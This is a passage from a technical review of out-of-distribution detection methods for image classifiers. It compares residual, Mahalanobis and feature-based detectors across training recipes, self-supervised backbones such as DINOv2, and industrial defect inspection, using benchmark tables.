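The most accurate network has one of the lowest AUROCs. But accuracy alone explains little of the difference in AUROC between networks, since timm A2 and timm A1h differ by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy but by 11 in AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes ID and OOD images overlap more.

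The recipe also changes which detector works best. An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of OOD data, 10% to the network and only 7% to the detector. Another 21% came from the interaction between network and detector, meaning that a detector does better or worse on particular networks than its average would predict. The reported F-value of 8.47 implies that chance alone would produce an interaction accounting for only about 2.5% of the variation.

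When Krumpl and colleagues left out near-OOD data, the interaction's share rose to 33%. All the detectors had performed poorly on that data, which hid some of the differences between them. Contamination may have contributed, because SSB-Hard was one of the two near-OOD datasets.

The reordering also shows in the Friedman test. Its reported statistic of 468, for 56 networks and 21 detectors, corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.41 between two networks. The correlation would be 1 if the training recipe did not affect the order of the detectors, and about 0 if the orders were unrelated. The ranking of detectors on one ResNet-50 is therefore some guide to their ranking on another, but not a reliable one.

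SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, at 6.54. NNGuide, ASH (which prunes and rescales features) and fDBD were next, so ViM was not in the top five. Krumpl and colleagues retuned SCALE and ASH for each network using some OOD images, while ViM and the Mahalanobis distance had no settings to tune. This gave SCALE and ASH an advantage they would not have without OOD examples.

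They also checked whether detectors mistake misclassified ID images for OOD ones:

| Detector | AUROC against correctly classified ID images (%) | AUROC against misclassified ID images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The maximum softmax probability is the best of the three when the ID images are correctly classified and by far the worst when they are not. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so their evaluation may have favoured logit-based scores, including those that performed best on VGG-13.

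Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with strong regularisation or other advanced methods. These detectors include nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean. SCALE and ReAct depend more on the activation patterns that ordinary training produces. Different training recipes could also help explain why the energy score did no better than guessing on Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 but worked well on Zöngür and colleagues' ResNet-50.

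## Evidence from self-supervised and other pretrained features

Unlike all the networks in the previous comparisons, a self-supervised backbone has not had a final stage of training on the ID classes. This changes which detectors are available and what a low-variance direction means.

The energy score, the largest logit and ViM all require logits, so a backbone without a head needs one added before they can be computed. The added head is usually a linear probe, a linear layer trained on labelled ID features while the backbone stays fixed. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance needs labels but no head, and the PCA residual needs neither. Adding a head can hurt detection, as it probably did for ViM on the medical images in *MaRS*, which also tested DINOv3 features.

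There is also less reason to expect the variance of self-supervised features to concentrate in C − 1 directions. Neural collapse comes from a loss that pulls the features of each class together, and a self-supervised loss doesn't use class labels. If the loss favors similar features for two crops of one photograph and different features for different photographs, two pictures of the same breed of dog should end up with different features. The directions that encode background, pose and lighting may then keep a large variance.

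The low-variance directions therefore depend more on the ID data than on the training task. Suppose the ID data are photographs of pets. A broadly pretrained backbone probably has a feature direction that encodes wheels, but pet photographs hardly vary along it, so a car would stand out. If the ID data are instead ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are vehicles, the variance along that direction is large and a new kind of vehicle looks ordinary. Pretrained features should thus give the clearest residuals when the ID data are much narrower than the pretraining data.

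### Twenty-one transformers on ImageNet

The broadest comparison is *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, by Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz. They used ImageNet-1K as the ID data and measured FPR95 on NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-Hard, OpenImage-O and Textures. Their full comparison of detectors covers 21 transformers, but only two had never been trained on class labels. These were DINOv2, which was trained to produce similar features for different views of an image, and EVA02, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The others had some training on labels from ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K or both.

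The table gives the average FPR95 (%) over the five datasets for some of the networks.

| Network | Class labels used in training | Largest logit | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | None | 32.8 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
| EVA02 | None | 39.5 | 38.8 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K | 34.3 | 32.9 | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-1K | 55.3 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 |
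| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 58.9 | 37.1 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-21K | 25.8 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| BEiTv2 | ImageNet-1K | 50.7 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 39.1 |

ViM has the lowest FPR95 of all ten scores on both networks trained without labels, but its performance seems to come mostly from the logits. The largest logit alone has an FPR95 only 3.9 percentage points higher than ViM's on DINOv2 and 0.7 points higher on EVA02.

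Fine-tuning EVA02 on ImageNet-1K lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 53.4% to 37.6%, in line with Müller and Hein's finding for ViTs, but raised that of the largest logit from 39.5% to 55.3%. The fine-tuned version also takes larger images, so fine-tuning may not account for all of these changes. Averaged over the 17 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the largest logit has an FPR95 of 53.5% and ViM 38.9%. Over the other four networks, the averages are 33.1% and 32.5%. The residual thus appears to help ViM most after fine-tuning, when the logits have become less reliable.

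DINOv2 shows that a network can learn good features for the Mahalanobis distance without labels. Its average FPR95 of 33.8% is lower than that of 14 of the 17 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The rate varies widely across datasets, from 1.4% on iNaturalist to 42.4% on NINCO and 77.3% on SSB-Hard. The SSB-Hard rate is high partly because that dataset contains known objects.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that the relative distance helps most on networks pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. This holds for the three trained on ImageNet-21K labels, including a supervised ViT whose FPR95 fell from 53.2% to 39.8%. But on DINOv2 the relative distance is 7.6 percentage points worse. The relative distance subtracts the distance to the overall mean, which removes most of what a residual detector would use, so in DINOv2 the deviations that all classes share probably contain useful information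 about unfamiliar images.

### Where the signal lies in these networks

To find the directions responsible, Janiak and colleagues split the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance into its terms along the eigenvectors of the within-class covariance. For each direction they computed

Sᵢ = (average yᵢ² over OOD images − average yᵢ² over ID images) / λᵢ

where yᵢ is the image's distance from the nearest class mean along direction i. They then recomputed FPR95 with only the first K directions, or only the last K.

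Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. The supervised ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached its best FPR95 with mainly the low-variance directions. In that network, the directions in which images of the same class differ most apparently added noise to the distance computed over all directions.

A large Sᵢ did not guarantee a low FPR95. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had a larger separation in many directions than the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, yet detected OOD images no better. Sᵢ compares only averages, so it doesn't measure how much the values for individual images overlap.

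### Predicting success from ID features

Janiak and colleagues also looked for a property of the ID features that would predict how well the Mahalanobis distance works. Their best candidate is the product m|s|.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension m, which estimates how many directions the data fill in the neighbourhood of a typical feature. If r_j is the distance from a feature to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for that feature is

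−[(1/k) Σⱼ log(r_j / r_k)]⁻¹

with k = 50, and m is the average over the dataset. The idea is that the number of neighbours within a given radius grows faster in more dimensions. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid volume, it takes in eight times as many, so more of the 50 neighbours lie near the outer edge.

The second number, s, is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before. Over 768 directions, this makes the largest eigenvalue about 2,100 times the smallest, while a slope of −0.005 makes it about 46 times the smallest.

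Across networks, a lower product went with a lower FPR95. Taken at face value, this favours networks whose within-class variance is relatively even, which may seem odd if small variances are what make unfamiliar inputs stand out. One explanation is that very small variances also make the scores of familiar images erratic. If pᵢ is the share of an image's squared deviation that lies along direction i, then

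Δ² = ‖x − μ_c‖² Σᵢ pᵢ/λᵢ

Suppose features vary in two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two ID images each lie at a Euclidean distance of 1 from their class mean. If the low-variance direction holds 1% of the first image's squared deviation and 3% of the second's, their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.99 and 3.97. A difference of two percentage points therefore about doubles the squared distance. A steeper spectrum magnifies such differences, which spreads out the ID scores and raises the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

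Janiak and colleagues give a different account, in which a high local dimension makes up for less compact classes and vice versa. That would explain a product that stays roughly constant among good networks, but not why a low product is better.

### Changing how much feature length counts

The same study proposes a generalisation of Mahalanobis++. Instead of scaling every feature to length one, it uses

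φ_β(x) = x / ‖x‖^β

which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖x‖ to ‖x‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and β = 1 gives length-one features. Take two features of length 4 and 16. With β = 0.5 their lengths become 2 and 4, so the difference shrinks but does not vanish. With β = −0.5 they become 8 and 64. The covariance matrix has to be computed again after each change.

The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. To choose it without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| for each β between −2 and 2 and select the clearest peak or trough away from the ends of the range. They usually select a peak, even though networks with a lower m|s| did better. They acknowledge that a relation found across networks need not hold within a single network, but this leaves the rule with little theoretical support. They also fitted a three-term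 formula to how much the ID scores vary as β changes. Even with a separate fit for each network, the median rank correlation between the formula and the measured variability was only 0.54.

The gains from selecting β are modest. Over the 21 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the selected β, 37.6% with length-one features and 40.4% with unchanged features. ViM averaged 37.7%. The selected β beat both fixed settings on ten networks, tied with the better one on four and lost to at least one on seven. Its largest improvement over length-one features was on the label-free EVA02, from 44.6% to 40.6%. On DINOv2 it only matched the unchanged features.

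### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, use the residual differently. They worry that outliers in the training data inflate the covariance in some directions, so that an OOD image lying in one of those directions looks ordinary. To correct for this, they reduce the covariance in the direction of the input, but only within the residual subspace, to leave the main structure of the ID data intact.

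The detector scales each feature f to length one and computes its part f_r in the low-variance directions of the within-class covariance S_w. It then replaces S_w with S_w − f_r f_rᵀ and takes the distance to the nearest class mean. If Δ_c² is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, the adjusted one is

Δ_c² + ((f − μ_c)ᵀS_w⁻¹f_r)² / (1 − p), with p = f_rᵀS_w⁻¹f_r

The sign of the second term depends on p. For example, if a residual direction has a variance of 0.01 and a class mean of zero, an input with a component of 0.05 along it has p = 0.25. Subtracting 0.05² lowers the variance to 0.0075, so the direction's contribution to the squared distance rises from 0.25 to 0.33, as intended. But an input with a component of 0.5 has p = 25, and the subtraction leaves a "variance" of −0.24, so the direction's contribution falls from 25 to about −1.

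Guo and colleagues report that p is well above 1 on their ImageNet networks, and they prove a condition under which the total distance still cannot be negative. So for most inputs, the adjustment shortens the distance instead of making it more sensitive. When p is large, the residual's remaining contribution depends mainly on the angle between the input's whitened residual and the class mean's, and hardly on the length of the input's residual. The detector is therefore closer to CORE, which compares residual directions, than to ViM.

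They tested it on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and no linear head. These are averages over six OOD datasets:

| Score on DINO features | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NECO | 46.97 | 96.69 |
| SSD (a Mahalanobis method for self-supervised features) | 51.50 | 96.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.99 | 63.88 |
| Euclidean distance, length-one features | 88.10 | 49.89 |
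| Euclidean distance with the residual adjustment | 89.00 | 46.43 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.57 | 39.27 |
| Mahalanobis with the residual adjustment | 91.65 | 38.23 |

The adjustment adds only 0.08 percentage points of AUROC to the Mahalanobis distance, which already works very well. It helps the Euclidean distance more, lowering FPR95 by 3.5 points. In the Euclidean version, the covariance is the identity matrix and p is the squared length of f_r, which is below 1 for a feature of length 1, so the adjustment has the intended sign. The improvement suggests that DINO residuals contain some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but little that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't already capture.

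On DINO, NECO's ratio did not separate ID from OOD images at all, which is a reason to be cautious about simpler head-free scores. Whitening and class means evidently matter a great deal when the ID data are as broad as ImageNet. Guo and colleagues did not report the plain length of the PCA residual, which could behave differently.

Their ablation covers four supervised networks but not DINO. It compares the full detector with a version that subtracts the whole feature's f fᵀ instead of the residual's. Using only the residual raised the AUROC by 0.6 percentage points or less on a ViT and two DenseNets, but by 5.6 points, to 87.4%, on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Replacing the within-class covariance with the overall covariance, while keeping the residual projection, lowered the AUROC on the ViT from 94.3% to 82.7%.

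The full detector averaged 88.7% over four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 87.2% for ViM. Much of the improvement again came from the ResNet-50, and on the ViT the detector only equalled the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The published procedure inverts a matrix for every image, which takes about 2 milliseconds on a GPU. The expanded formula above gives the same result with a single inverse computed in advance.

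### Finding defects from one normal image

Industrial inspection has the opposite conditions to ImageNet, with very narrow ID data and a backbone trained on a wide range of images. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) shows that a plain PCA residual can work well in this setting. It uses the largest DINOv2 network without retraining it and fits the detector to between one and four flawless images of each product.

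Lendering and colleagues score small patches instead of whole images. DINOv2 divides a 672-by-672-pixel image into 2,304 patches and computes 1,536 numbers for each, which they average over seven middle layers. They add 30 rotated copies of each flawless image, so even one image yields about 71,000 patch features. PCA then keeps enough components to account for 99% of the variance. A new patch's score is the squared length of its residual, and an image's score is the average over its highest-scoring 1% of patches, about 23 patches.

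The table shows image-level AUROC (%) with one flawless image per product. VisA is a second inspection dataset, whose 12 products include circuit boards, candles and macaroni.

| Detector | How it judges patches | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Nearest stored normal patches | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| WinCLIP | CLIP similarity to text and to normal patches | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| AnomalyDINO | Nearest normal patches in DINOv2 features | 96.6 | 87.4 |
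| SubspaceAD | PCA residual in DINOv2 features | 97.1 | 93.2 |

SubspaceAD thus needs only one image to match the 96.7% that Rippel and colleagues obtained from all the flawless MVTec AD images with EfficientNet-B4 at its best level. The residual may not fully explain SubspaceAD's lead over AnomalyDINO, because larger backbones improved SubspaceAD, and its backbone has 1.1 billion parameters, while the timing comparison lists AnomalyDINO with at most 303 million. With all the flawless images available, AnomalyDINO scored slightly higher than SubspaceAD on MVTec AD (99.5% against 99.2%) and slightly lower on VisA (97.6% against 98.2%).

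Keeping anywhere from 95% to 99% of the variance gave nearly the same results. At 100%, the AUROC fell to 45.6% on MVTec AD and 35.3% on VisA. With every component kept, there is no residual and the score consists of rounding error, so the drop does not confirm that defects lie mainly in the residual subspace, as Lendering and colleagues say it does. A score computed inside the principal subspace would have tested that claim.

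The choice of layer mattered more. With four flawless images, features from the last layer alone gave an AUROC of 89.3% on VisA, compared with 94.1% for the middle layers. Lendering and colleagues attribute this to the deepest layers' tendency to replace local detail with information about the category. A newer and larger backbone, DINOv3 with 7 billion parameters, did not help. It reached 96.2% on MVTec AD and 92.8% on VisA from one image.

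The method works even without images known to be flawless. When Lendering and colleagues fitted PCA to the whole unlabelled test set for each product, the AUROC was 96.6% on MVTec AD and 94.1% on VisA. Most patches are normal even in a defective item, and defects are too rare and varied to shape the leading components.

### Why a scratch is easier to find than a new class

Flawless screws look much alike, so their patch features vary little along most directions. A scratch can stand out by activating just one of the many features that DINOv2 learned from other images. A new animal is harder to detect among ImageNet photographs, because they vary along far more directions and the known animals also have fur, eyes and grass around them. Scoring patches separately also helps detect scratches, because a small one has little effect on a feature that describes the whole image but can dominate the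 few patches that contain it.

SubspaceAD fails where these advantages disappear. When a transistor is missing from its circuit board, the exposed patches of board look normal, so the detector may miss the defect. It also struggles with swapped cables. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for new classes in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A detector trained on baskets may accept a cup as familiar because it has similar parts in a different arrangement, and checking each part separately will not reveal the difference.

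The normal data must also exclude the variation that should be detected. Transistors in MVTec AD always face the same way, and a rotated one counts as defective, so Lendering and colleagues left out the rotated copies for that product. Including these copies lowered the AUROC with one image from 96.6% to 89.1%, because the principal subspace then contained the defect. When normal items vary a lot, too much of their variation falls outside the subspace. The AUROC was only 80.4% for one type of macaroni in VisA, and harmless shadows and debris can also trigger false alarms.

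### CLIP, language and speech

Results for CLIP-pretrained networks conflict. Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance commonly had an FPR95 above 90% on NINCO when networks were pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Janiak and colleagues tested three such networks and found an FPR95 of 32% to 48% for the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 59% to 79% for the largest logit. Three networks are few compared with Müller and Hein's 74, but they show that feature-based detection can still work after CLIP pretraining. The fine-tuning recipe may explain the difference, but neither study isolates its effect.

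CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues describe how it encodes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between the image features and these text features. The text features replace a trained head, so the list of classes can change without changing the image features or their PCA residual.

Chen and colleagues' test of WDiscOOD on CLIP's image encoder is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues doubt its validity because nobody checked that CLIP's training data contained neither the OOD images nor similar ones. The same doubt applies to any backbone pretrained on a very large dataset, including the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

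The study of few-shot intent detection used text, but it computed the full Mahalanobis distance and did not isolate the residual. Guo and colleagues expect their adjustment to help with language and vision-language models but tested neither, and the experiments on DINOv2 and EVA02 also used only images. Computing a PCA residual for text or speech requires only a set of ID features, but these studies don't show whether unfamiliar sentences or recordings produce large residuals. The answer may depend on the layer, as it did for defects.

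## Unfamiliar inputs that leave little residual

A residual detector can miss an unfamiliar input for two reasons. The network's features may reflect what is unusual about the input, but along directions in which familiar images also vary a lot, or they may not reflect it at all. A better score can help in the first case, but the second requires a different network. Either could explain the short residuals of iNaturalist photographs in BiT, though other experiments distinguish the two causes more clearly.

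### When the change lies along high-variance directions

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied images that contain a foreign object, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. They found that most detectors work better when the object looks like the part of the image the classifier relies on. For a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though black ink looks less like a lesion. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

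To rule out other differences between the photographs, the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some of them. They turned reddish charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion, and most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts. They also ran an experiment with chest X-rays, in which the classifier had to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares pasted into the X-rays better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the effect reversed, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better.

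Anthony and colleagues report that feature-based detectors, such as nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance, lose an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour is dissimilar. Confidence-based detectors, in which they include ViM, lose 1.5. Averaging their ResNet-18 results separately for ink and charts gives these AUROCs (%):

| Detectors | Ink, similar colour | Ink, dissimilar colour | Charts, similar colour | Charts, dissimilar colour |
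|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 feature-based | 74.6 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| 13 confidence-based | 71.6 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 60.2 |

The difference between the two groups comes entirely from the ink. On the charts, both groups lose about two points, and the feature-based detectors are far better for either colour. The weakness on ink matters because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink.

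To explain the drop, Anthony and colleagues computed the principal components of an early layer of the ResNet-18. For each component k, they measured how well an image's value along it separates ink of similar colour from ink of dissimilar colour:

I_k = max(AUC_k, 1 − AUC_k)

A value of 0.5 means the component carries no information about the ink's colour, and a value of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between I_k and the logarithm of the component's ID variance. This correlation would be 1 if components with more variance always separated the colours better. It was 0.47 (p < 0.00015), so colour tends to lie along high-variance directions, though with many exceptions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these large variances, so they argue that even a large shift in colour adds little to the score.

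As a remedy, they remove from the features a "nuisance subspace" spanned by the five components with the highest I_k. They chose the components using the colour charts and tested the result on ink. The gap between the colours narrowed notably for several feature-based detectors. But this result fits their explanation poorly. Removing a direction gives it no weight, so if the problem were that colour counts for too little, removal should have widened the gap. Removal more likely helps because skin tone and lighting vary along the same directions in familiar photographs, and this variation obscures evidence in the other directions.

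A PCA residual also leaves out the directions of highest variance, but it can still miss unfamiliar inputs. On photographs of pills from MVTec AD, the residual score had an AUROC of 86.1% for ink of a similar colour and 69.0% for other ink. On metal nuts, the figures were 78.3% and 70.9%. These figures are rough because the two test sets contained only 18 and 16 images with ink.

The remedy also requires example artefacts in several colours, and it deals only with colour. Randomly changing the colours of training images avoids the need for these examples, but it helped some detectors and hurt others. The stronger version also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

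### When training has erased the direction

In the ink experiments, the features still contained much of the information that the detectors missed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can remove such information. It studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain, such as satellite pictures from one sensor. What all satellite pictures have in common does not help to tell a forest from a river, so representing it does not lower the training loss. An image from another domain may then differ from the training images mainly in ways that the features do not capture. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

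A linear model shows why an unfamiliar input can leave little residual. Suppose an input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label, 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes the feature Ax, and training penalises large entries in A. Responding to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A maps those directions to zero. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by a shift δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the two inputs have identical features.

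Real networks rarely reach this extreme, so Yang and colleagues also give a theorem for partial collapse. It splits each feature into a part inside the class subspace and a residual. If the residuals of both ID and OOD inputs have an average squared length of at most τ², and the parts inside the subspace differ between the two groups by at most ε, then the nearest-neighbour distances of the two groups differ by at most ε + 4τ². This difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one would have to move one group's nearest-neighbour distances to turn them into the other's.

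The bound does not hold as printed, because its proof mixes squared and ordinary distances. Suppose every ID feature lies at the origin and every OOD feature lies 0.01 away from it, outside the class subspace. Then ε = 0 and τ = 0.01, so the bound is 0.0004, but the scores differ by 0.01. Even a corrected bound on the difference in scores would not rule out detection. In this example the difference is tiny, yet the AUROC is 100% because every OOD input scores above every ID input. Short OOD residuals prevent detection only if they are also short relative to those of ID images.

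The erasure seems to have been only partial. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight single-domain datasets and computed the effective rank of the features, which equals n when n directions share the variance equally. On six datasets, the effective rank was within 15% of the number of classes. For slides of colon tissue with six training classes, it was 5.2, out of 2,048 feature dimensions. Even so, OOD images had longer residuals on average than ID images in 38 of 40 combinations of dataset and class split.

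The degree of collapse was also a poor predictor of how badly detection failed. Clothing and food photographs both produced severe collapse by this measure, but their error rates differed widely. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from other domains, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 6.3% of the ID images for clothing and 52.2% for food.

The clearest evidence of erasure comes from DINOv2. Without fine-tuning, the small version detected images from other domains with an average AUROC of 99.6% using the Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning on each single-domain dataset, the same architecture and detector reached only 91.4%. Müller and Hein found that fine-tuning on ImageNet improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, but ImageNet's classes cover many kinds of scene and object, so training on them is more likely to preserve varied features.

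The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses the unmodified DINOv2 as a teacher:

1. Run each training image through DINOv2 and subtract the mean of all the training features.
2. Remove the directions spanned by the differences between the class means, which leaves a residual.
3. Train the classifier as usual, but with an additional small network that must predict the direction of this residual from the classifier's own feature.

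The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual residuals. After training, DINOv2 and the extra network can be discarded, so the classifier runs as fast as before. The table gives average AUROCs (%) over the eight datasets for ResNet-50s. "Other domains" means images of a different kind, and "new classes" means held-out classes from the same domain.

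| Detector | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | New classes, ordinary training | New classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 77.6 |
| ViM | 90.8 | 95.3 | 73.7 | 78.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Energy | 81.7 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 77.0 |

With the remedy, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly rejected 13.9% of ID images in tests against images from other domains, down from 25.6%. Classification accuracy rose or barely changed on seven datasets and fell by 4.1 percentage points on photographs of yoga poses. Even before the remedy, the detectors that use features outperformed the energy score on other domains, which is further evidence that their signal had not disappeared.

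The remedy probably works less directly than its description suggests. Step 1 subtracts the mean of the training features, which removes whatever all the training images have in common. The classifier can therefore learn from DINOv2 only how satellite pictures differ from one another, not what distinguishes them from other images. Learning these differences probably forces it to keep a wider range of features, some of which also respond to other domains. Consistent with this, the effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on the colon slides.

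The teacher helped much less when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on other domains rose only from 91.4% to 92.0%. If there is enough compute for a second network, an unmodified DINOv2 could instead run alongside the classifier to detect images from other domains. It would not help much with new classes from the same domain, for which its AUROC was only 62.3%.

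### When the informative directions differ between classes

New classes are hard to detect partly because they share many properties with the known ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* argues that a near-OOD image activates the features characteristic of its predicted class about as strongly as a real member of that class does. Its feature vector then stays close to the familiar data as a whole, so a single residual subspace for all classes does little to distinguish it.

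The image can still be unusual for its predicted class. Suppose one feature direction encodes stripes. The variance along it is large across all animal photographs but small among zebras, which are all striped. If the classifier labels a faintly striped animal as a zebra, the image's value along this direction may be ordinary for animals but far outside the range for zebras.

The proposed detector, PLUS, measures such deviations along 16 directions per class. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each feature from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, here at most 32 out of 6,144. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions most active on average in that class's training images, and computes the mean and covariance of the class's features within the subspace those directions span. A new image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance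 from the mean of its predicted class, measured in that class's subspace. PLUS standardises this score on ID images and adds half of it to the standardised score of an existing detector.

The table shows the effect of adding different versions of this signal to Mahalanobis++. The AUROCs (%) are averages over the two near-OOD datasets, NINCO and SSB-Hard.

| Signal added to Mahalanobis++ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
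|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| 16 most active directions, covariance of each class | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| 16 most active directions, one covariance for all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| 16 random directions, covariance of each class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| Principal components of each class, covariance of each class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |

PLUS raises the AUROC by 1.36 to 3.51 percentage points, while random directions slightly lower it. The gain therefore depends on choosing directions that matter to the class. On the ResNet-50, it also depends almost entirely on giving each class its own covariance. The sparse autoencoder matters less, since ordinary principal components of each class do slightly better on the two transformers and worse on the ResNet-50.

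The directions in which a class is most active probably lie mostly in the overall principal subspace, so a class-agnostic residual would miss most of them. Whitening still matters within these directions, so the low-variance idea applies to new classes too, but the relevant variance is that within a class.

Adding PLUS raised the average near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks. For ViM, the AUROC rose from 77.0% to 79.9% on the ViT and from 72.0% to 77.4% on the ResNet-50. SSB-Hard contains many known objects, but this contamination cannot explain the improvement, because PLUS also helped on NINCO in 125 of the 126 detector-network combinations. The improvement also doesn't come merely from adding two scores together, since adding PLUS to two already combined detectors improved near-OOD detection for all 714 pairs tested.

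PLUS helps little with far-OOD textures. On the transformers, its signal alone had an AUROC of about 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. With ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, adding it to the 18 detectors hurt detection on Textures as often as it helped. The residual has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, as it did in ActSub. Near-OOD detection also remains far from reliable, since Mahalanobis++ with PLUS reaches only about 80%.

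### Do these detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that improvements of this kind cannot solve the basic problem. A feature-based detector tests whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, but the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. The detector can fail because inputs from the two distributions have indistinguishable features, or because the features that would separate them are obscured by irrelevant ones.

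In one test of indistinguishable features, a ResNet-18 trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks was shown images of dogs. The network could tell cats from the other two classes without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% for detecting the dogs as out-of-distribution.

For ImageNet classifiers, they estimated the overlap by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, and called its error on held-out images irreducible. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, this error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. But the error is irreducible only for linear detectors. Suppose ID features lie close to zero along some direction, while half the OOD features lie at 1 and the other half at −1. No linear classifier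 can separate ID from OOD features along this direction, but the length of the residual separates them perfectly.

The argument about irrelevant features is stronger. Li and colleagues ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and kept whichever number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A deployed detector cannot choose components this way because it has no OOD features. The choice also did not transfer between datasets. With a small ViT, components selected for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

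Another of their experiments suggests that whitening can magnify irrelevant features. They gradually replaced the within-class covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which removes the extra weight on low-variance directions. Detection on ImageNet-OOD improved at every step, even as the resulting model fitted the ID features worse. Differences in feature length may explain part of the improvement, since they distort the Mahalanobis distance on other ResNet-50s.

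In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, ViM improved little or not at all on the Mahalanobis distance for the ViTs. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, in which ViM barely beat the Mahalanobis distance on the ViT. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler combination, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. It helped on Textures with many networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

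The best reply to the objection starts from a piece of algebra that Li and colleagues use against generative models. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

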